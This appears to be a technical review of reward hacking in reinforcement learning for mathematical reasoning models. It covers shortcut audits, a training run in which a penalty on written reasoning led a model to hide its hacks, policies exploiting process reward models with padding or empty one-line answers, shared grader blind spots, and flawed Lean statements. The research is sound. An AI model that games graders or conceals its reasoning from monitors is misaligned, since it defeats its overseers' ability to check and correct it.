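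Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds because the judges missed shortcuts more often than they flagged solutions wrongly. But with those error rates, the judges would overstate any true shortcut rate below about 30%. The error rates may differ in the full collection, since the labelled sample deliberately included extra suspicious solutions, but "lower bound" is too strong for the models with the fewest flags.

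The audit involved no training, and Ren and colleagues only conjecture that rewards for final answers encourage shortcuts. Successive versions of GPT and Gemini used fewer shortcuts, and so did Claude Opus until version 4.8, so the problem does not simply grow with each round of training. The form of the answer may also matter. The rate was 42% on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam but 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics test whose answers are formulas and so harder to guess. This difference fits the reasoning behind Moonshot's filter.

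Instructions alone removed many of the shortcuts. Ren and colleagues told three models that only a derivation would earn credit, that systematic search was acceptable where the problem called for it, and that they could decline to answer. The shortcut rate fell from 22.3% to 12.6%, while the share of correct answers without a shortcut hardly changed (34.7% before, 35.1% after). A stricter prompt cut shortcuts to 6.9%, but it also reduced correct answers without a shortcut to 31.3%, because the models declined more problems they could have solved.

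### A penalty that taught a model to stop mentioning shortcuts

Rewarding good reasoning or penalising bad reasoning can change what a model writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for it, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

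During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning text likely caused the drop in mentions.

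If the 26% increase applies to the same hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that hacking was declining.

If two solutions take the same shortcut and only one mentions it, the penalty leaves the other with the higher reward, whether or not training also discourages the shortcut.

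A grader can still check a mathematical derivation line by line, and a proof can be valid even if the policy remembered the answer before writing it. Its validity does not show whether the policy remembered the answer, searched for it or exploited the grader. The written reasoning is useful evidence of that only as long as the policy has no incentive to change what the reasoning reveals.

One way to keep both benefits is to base the reward only on the final write-up, not on the reasoning before it. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 already separate the two with tags, whereas Mang and colleagues' grader scored the entire response. Separation may not be enough, because the same network writes both parts and rewarding one could affect the other. Neither Mang and colleagues' experiment nor Google's figures show whether it is.

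In their strictest prompt, Ren and colleagues ask a model to label each key step as derived or guessed, and to decline the problem if any key step is a guess. This can work at test time, when the labels don't affect any reward. A training reward based on the labels would encourage the policy to label its guesses as derived.

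## Graders for reasoning steps and proofs

Process reward models score the individual steps of a solution, so a sound step can earn credit even when the final answer is wrong. They could also help GRPO compare a group of eight wrong solutions, which would all get the same final-answer reward. But the scores come from a trained model, and in one experiment a policy learned to exploit such a model within 100 training steps.

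### How step scores become one reward

At each step, the reward model reads the problem and the solution so far and outputs a number, typically between 0 and 1. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models that estimate how likely the solution is to reach the correct answer from those that judge whether the step itself is correct. A step can be correct without bringing the solution closer to the answer, for example if it states something true but useless.

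If each solution gets a single reward, the training program has to combine the step scores. Suppose a wrong solution to the subset problem has three steps: each element is either in a subset or out of it (score 0.9), so there are 2 × 19 = 38 subsets (0.1), and the answer is 38 (0.2). The policy could add four easy steps at the start, such as restating the problem, that each score 0.95.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum | Product |
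|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three steps at 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Wrong, three steps | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| Wrong, with four easy steps added | 5.0 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.015 |

Under the sum, the padded wrong solution earns almost twice as much as the correct one. The average also rewards padding, though here the padded solution still scores below the correct one. The minimum stays at 0.1, because adding a step cannot raise the lowest score. The product falls slightly, but it also penalises long correct solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.9 have a product of only 0.35.

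*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) warned that a policy could collect a very high total reward by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies gives most steps a reward of zero and penalises only those with low scores. Another rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so extra steps no longer raise the total.

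Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones. In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), policies trained this way learned to plan without solving anything, and training collapsed almost immediately. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong solution opened with three planning steps, followed by six solving steps, several of them wrong. Summing gave the first planning step a credit of +2.54. Replacing the sum with a smoothed version of the minimum gave that step −0.14 and the first wrong step −0.32, the largest penalty in the solution.

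With this change, process rewards matched the results of answer rewards in about 30% of the training steps. Adding correct-answer rewards for a tenth of the data produced the best model, which averaged 53.3% across five benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues also saw policies shrink their solutions to one step or none. Using the minimum score can encourage this, since deleting a step may raise the lowest score but never reduces it.

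Another approach is to look only for the first mistake. *Cliff* (2026) considers giving the sound opening of a wrong solution a fraction of a correct solution's credit. A policy could then earn more reward by lengthening the opening. The analysis shows that only a very small fraction prevents this, and the main experiments set it to zero. But a longer sound opening can also be real progress, so ruling out all such gains leaves some real progress unrewarded.

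Planning without solving also occurs outside mathematics. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a result. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented most of the damage. On three kinds of task, the agent then scored 0.568, compared with 0.559 when trained on outcomes alone. On a fourth, it improved by 0.141, compared with 0.050.

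Liu and colleagues find that process models help more clearly with choosing among finished solutions than with reinforcement learning. When the scores are used only to choose a solution, the policy doesn't change in response to them.

### Do process models check the logic?

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested open process models from two families. The Skywork models estimate the chance of success, so the researchers used the last step's score as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, so they used the lowest step score.

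GPT-4o first changed solutions or questions in ways that either preserved the reasoning or broke it. The table shows the average change in score for the two 7-billion-parameter models.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
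| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

The table shows that both graders miss a lot of broken logic but respond to more than style. Skywork's scores changed little when a solution contained false assumptions, and neither model's scores fell much when the solution had nothing to do with the question. These results fit Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that process models detect fluent writing rather than verify reasoning. But rewording barely changed either model's scores, as should be true of a good grader, and Qwen usually detected changed numbers and false assumptions.

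Stronger evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only process scores as rewards. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model graded the steps, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. When the Qwen reward model graded them, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistake, so a grader that checks for mistakes gives it full marks. Almost the same sentence fooled the LLM judges that Zhao and colleagues tested.

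The Qwen model had passed an earlier test, in which the researchers searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, these tokens raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 but slightly lowered Qwen's. That attack could only add text to a flawed solution, which rarely helps when the lowest score counts, whereas the policy could leave the solution out. Both process models output only scores, as discriminative graders do, but this did not protect them.

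To find out what the Skywork model had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. Rephrasing had hardly affected scores in the earlier test, though that test used the larger Skywork model. The other 57% of the gain could come from any feature that survives rephrasing, such as longer or more elaborate arguments. It does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy barely moved.

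AIME problems were also far too hard for this policy, which made exploitation more likely. The experiment doesn't show how the same process models would behave on problems the policy can often solve.

### Consulting the process model only when every answer fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained on easier problems from MATH in *VeriGate*. They multiplied the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and used the product in place of the correct-answer reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy ended at 31.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.1% after ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored almost the same as with GRPO (92.0% versus 92.3%). Size may explain the difference, but the larger model's training also updated only a small set of added weights and allowed responses four times as long.

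Their remedy, VeriGate, gives Math-Verify priority over the process model. If some of the eight sampled answers are correct and others are wrong, training follows ordinary GRPO and ignores the process model. If all eight are wrong, the process model supplies the reward. That case is common. Before training, the smaller policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems, and after one pass through the data the figure was still 39.9%.

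When VeriGate uses the process model, it credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then compares this total with the average over all steps in the group. The table separates the effect of this step-by-step credit from that of using the process model only when every answer fails. The last column is the mean over six benchmarks for the smaller policy.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Mean of six |
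|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, GRPO | 71.1% | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| Correct answers, Dr. GRPO | 71.8% | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, always | 31.2% | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only if all answers fail | 71.0% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| Step-by-step credit, always | 67.7% | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Step-by-step credit, only if all answers fail (VeriGate) | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.8% |

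Most of the gain came from restricting the process model, which raised the mean from 10.0% to 26.7% even with the crude product. Step-by-step credit added another 1.1 points. VeriGate's mean was 3.0 points higher than GRPO's and only 1.2 points higher than that of Dr. GRPO, which needs no process model. Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 20% over GRPO, a figure that averages relative gains, including an 84% gain on one small benchmark.

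VeriGate also returns to summing the step scores. Suppose a group contained only the short and the padded wrong solutions from the first table. The four easy steps would receive advantages between +0.23 and +1.95, while the one useful step, that each element is either in or out, would receive −0.34. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the totals in a group equally does not change the advantages, but this does not protect against padding, which raises some totals more than others. VeriGate uses the process model only when no answer in the group is correct, so the risk is greatest on problems the policy never solves.

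On a selected set of such problems, policies trained with either method answered correctly less than 2% of the time. The process model used in training gave the product-trained policy's solutions an average score of 0.51, while a different process model gave them 0.03. For the VeriGate-trained policy's solutions, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. The VeriGate-trained policy was therefore less closely fitted to its own grader's quirks, but it solved no more of the hard problems.

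### A proof grader and a grader for its criticisms

A proof problem already states its conclusion, so Math-Verify has no final answer to compare and cannot act as a safeguard. DeepSeek had left proofs out of DeepSeek-R1's training for this reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes how the company trained a language model to grade proofs without a reference solution.

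The grader lists a proof's faults and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored an initial set of machine-written proofs. The grader's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the grader's.

A grader that gives a bad proof 0 earns this reward in full even if every fault it lists is imaginary. DeepSeek therefore trained a second grader, using experts' ratings of such criticisms, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Multiplying the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 without reducing scoring accuracy. But the second grader also measured this improvement, so part of it could come from the first grader learning what the second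 rates highly.

The policy has to write a proof and then assess it. If the proof deserves s, the policy gives itself s′, and the second grader rates the self-assessment m, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m$$

provided that the response has the right format. With a well-argued self-assessment (m = 1), a correct proof that the policy recognises as correct earns 1. A wrong proof earns 0.24 if the policy admits that it is worthless and nothing if the policy calls it correct. On a problem where every proof fails, GRPO therefore still reinforces honest assessment. It doesn't reinforce a serious attempt over an empty one that admits failure, because both earn 0.24.

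A stronger policy makes subtler mistakes, so the grader has to improve too. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses at first but only 17% as the model writing them got stronger. DeepSeek retrained its grader on new proofs, labelling them as follows:

1. The grader writes several independent criticisms of each proof.
2. The second grader votes several times on each criticism that reports a fault, and the majority decides whether it is valid.
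3. If enough of the criticisms with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault turns out to be real, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or out of the data set.

In the last two rounds, these labels replaced human labels entirely. DeepSeek reports that they agreed well with experts' judgments but gives no figure. The method can catch faults the grader detects only occasionally, but if the grader never detects a proof's fault, the proof gets a score of 1, and retraining then teaches the grader to keep accepting that fault.

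The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal result, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition whose best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's own grader. The scores required a large search at test time, in which the model started with 64 proofs for each problem, criticised each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. DeepSeek reports no comparable training run without the second grader, so that grader's contribution to these scores is unknown.

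### Sixteen favourable verdicts

Nvidia built on this method for the 2026 olympiad. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely kept DeepSeek's reward but dropped the self-assessment part, so only the proof's score counted. They trained on 9,597 problems that their starting model could solve in one to three of four attempts, which avoids most groups of attempts with identical rewards. Their system of three models scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

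During the search, the system accepted a proof only if two of its models gave it full marks in all 16 of their verdicts. Official graders gave full marks to four of the six submitted proofs and one point each to the other two. The system estimated its total score at about 32 points, and a separate jury of language models gave about the same figure. Both estimates exceeded the official total entirely because they gave the two failed proofs too many points. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot" in model-based grading.

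The error is small, two points out of 42 in a single contest, but it shows why agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones, because they make the same mistakes.

The grader's scores were still useful for ranking proofs. When the search continued after the contest, it found a new proof for one of the failed problems. The grader did not accept this proof but scored it above the submitted one, and independent mathematicians gave it 4 points out of 7.

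### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a formal language for mathematics. Its kernel, a small trusted program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. Persuasive writing has no effect on it, which makes it an attractive source of rewards. But someone first has to translate the problem into Lean, and the kernel checks the proof only against that translation, so it can't guarantee that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

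*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems and found faults in the translation, the evaluation software and the original problems.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing condition | A problem about 997 points does not require them to be distinct, which makes it false |
| Missing part | A problem asks for an inequality and for when equality occurs, but the Lean version omits the second question |
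| Wrong kind of number | "Positive integers" become natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean |
| Lean's arithmetic | For natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0 |
| Evaluation loophole | The file assumes the result as an axiom, so a proof can simply cite it |
| Error in the source | The original problem swaps two variables in a formula |

The researchers' automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings on about 10,000 problems. Both totals count some problems several times because the audit covered 13 released versions of the five collections. Not every warning marks a real error. The most common kind, with 1,518 cases, means that the program could not rule out a division by zero. The researchers checked a sample of 55 warnings by hand and found that 42 were real. The programs automatically confirmed the defect for 398 warnings, for example by finding a counterexample.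 Half of these (199) are axioms in one collection, ProverBench.

A small slip made an early Lean version of a 2011 IMO shortlist problem, in the CombiBench collection, trivially true. The problem concerns an infinite word of a's and b's that repeats with smallest period N, where N is greater than 2^n, and asks for a proof that at least n shorter words have a certain property. The Lean version defined "smallest period" by requiring that no natural number below N be a period. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, which always counts as a period because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. Since 0 is less than N, the conditions contradict each other.

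A prover can derive a contradiction from these conditions in a few lines. Since anything follows from a contradiction, it can then prove the required conclusion without mentioning the shorter words. The kernel correctly accepts this proof. Requiring the smaller period to be greater than 0 fixes the statement, and the collection's maintainers have since corrected it.

Provers have benefited from such defects. Harmonic's Aristotle system solved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended when he posed it, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof. A bug in older versions of Lean also let a proof appear successful without reaching the kernel, and at least three published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and the community has released a stricter checker that limits which axioms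 and shortcuts a proof may use.

Defects in problem statements can also lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In training, an impossible statement only wastes computation, but one with contradictory conditions is worse because it rewards the policy for searching for the contradiction, a strategy that would work on every problem with a similar defect. The audit involved no training, so it does not show how often policies learn this strategy.

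Checking translations is difficult even for specialists. The audit lists a theorem about linear maps as defective because it omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. The audit calls this condition necessary, but the theorem holds in every vector space if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean's standard mathematical library does. Language models cannot yet replace careful reading. On 92 problems with known labels, the most accurate model found 87% of the translation errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real.

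The need to translate answers into Lean also limits its use as a grader for ordinary mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Its precision is 84.5%, meaning that about one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong. This precision is well below that of rule-based checkers.
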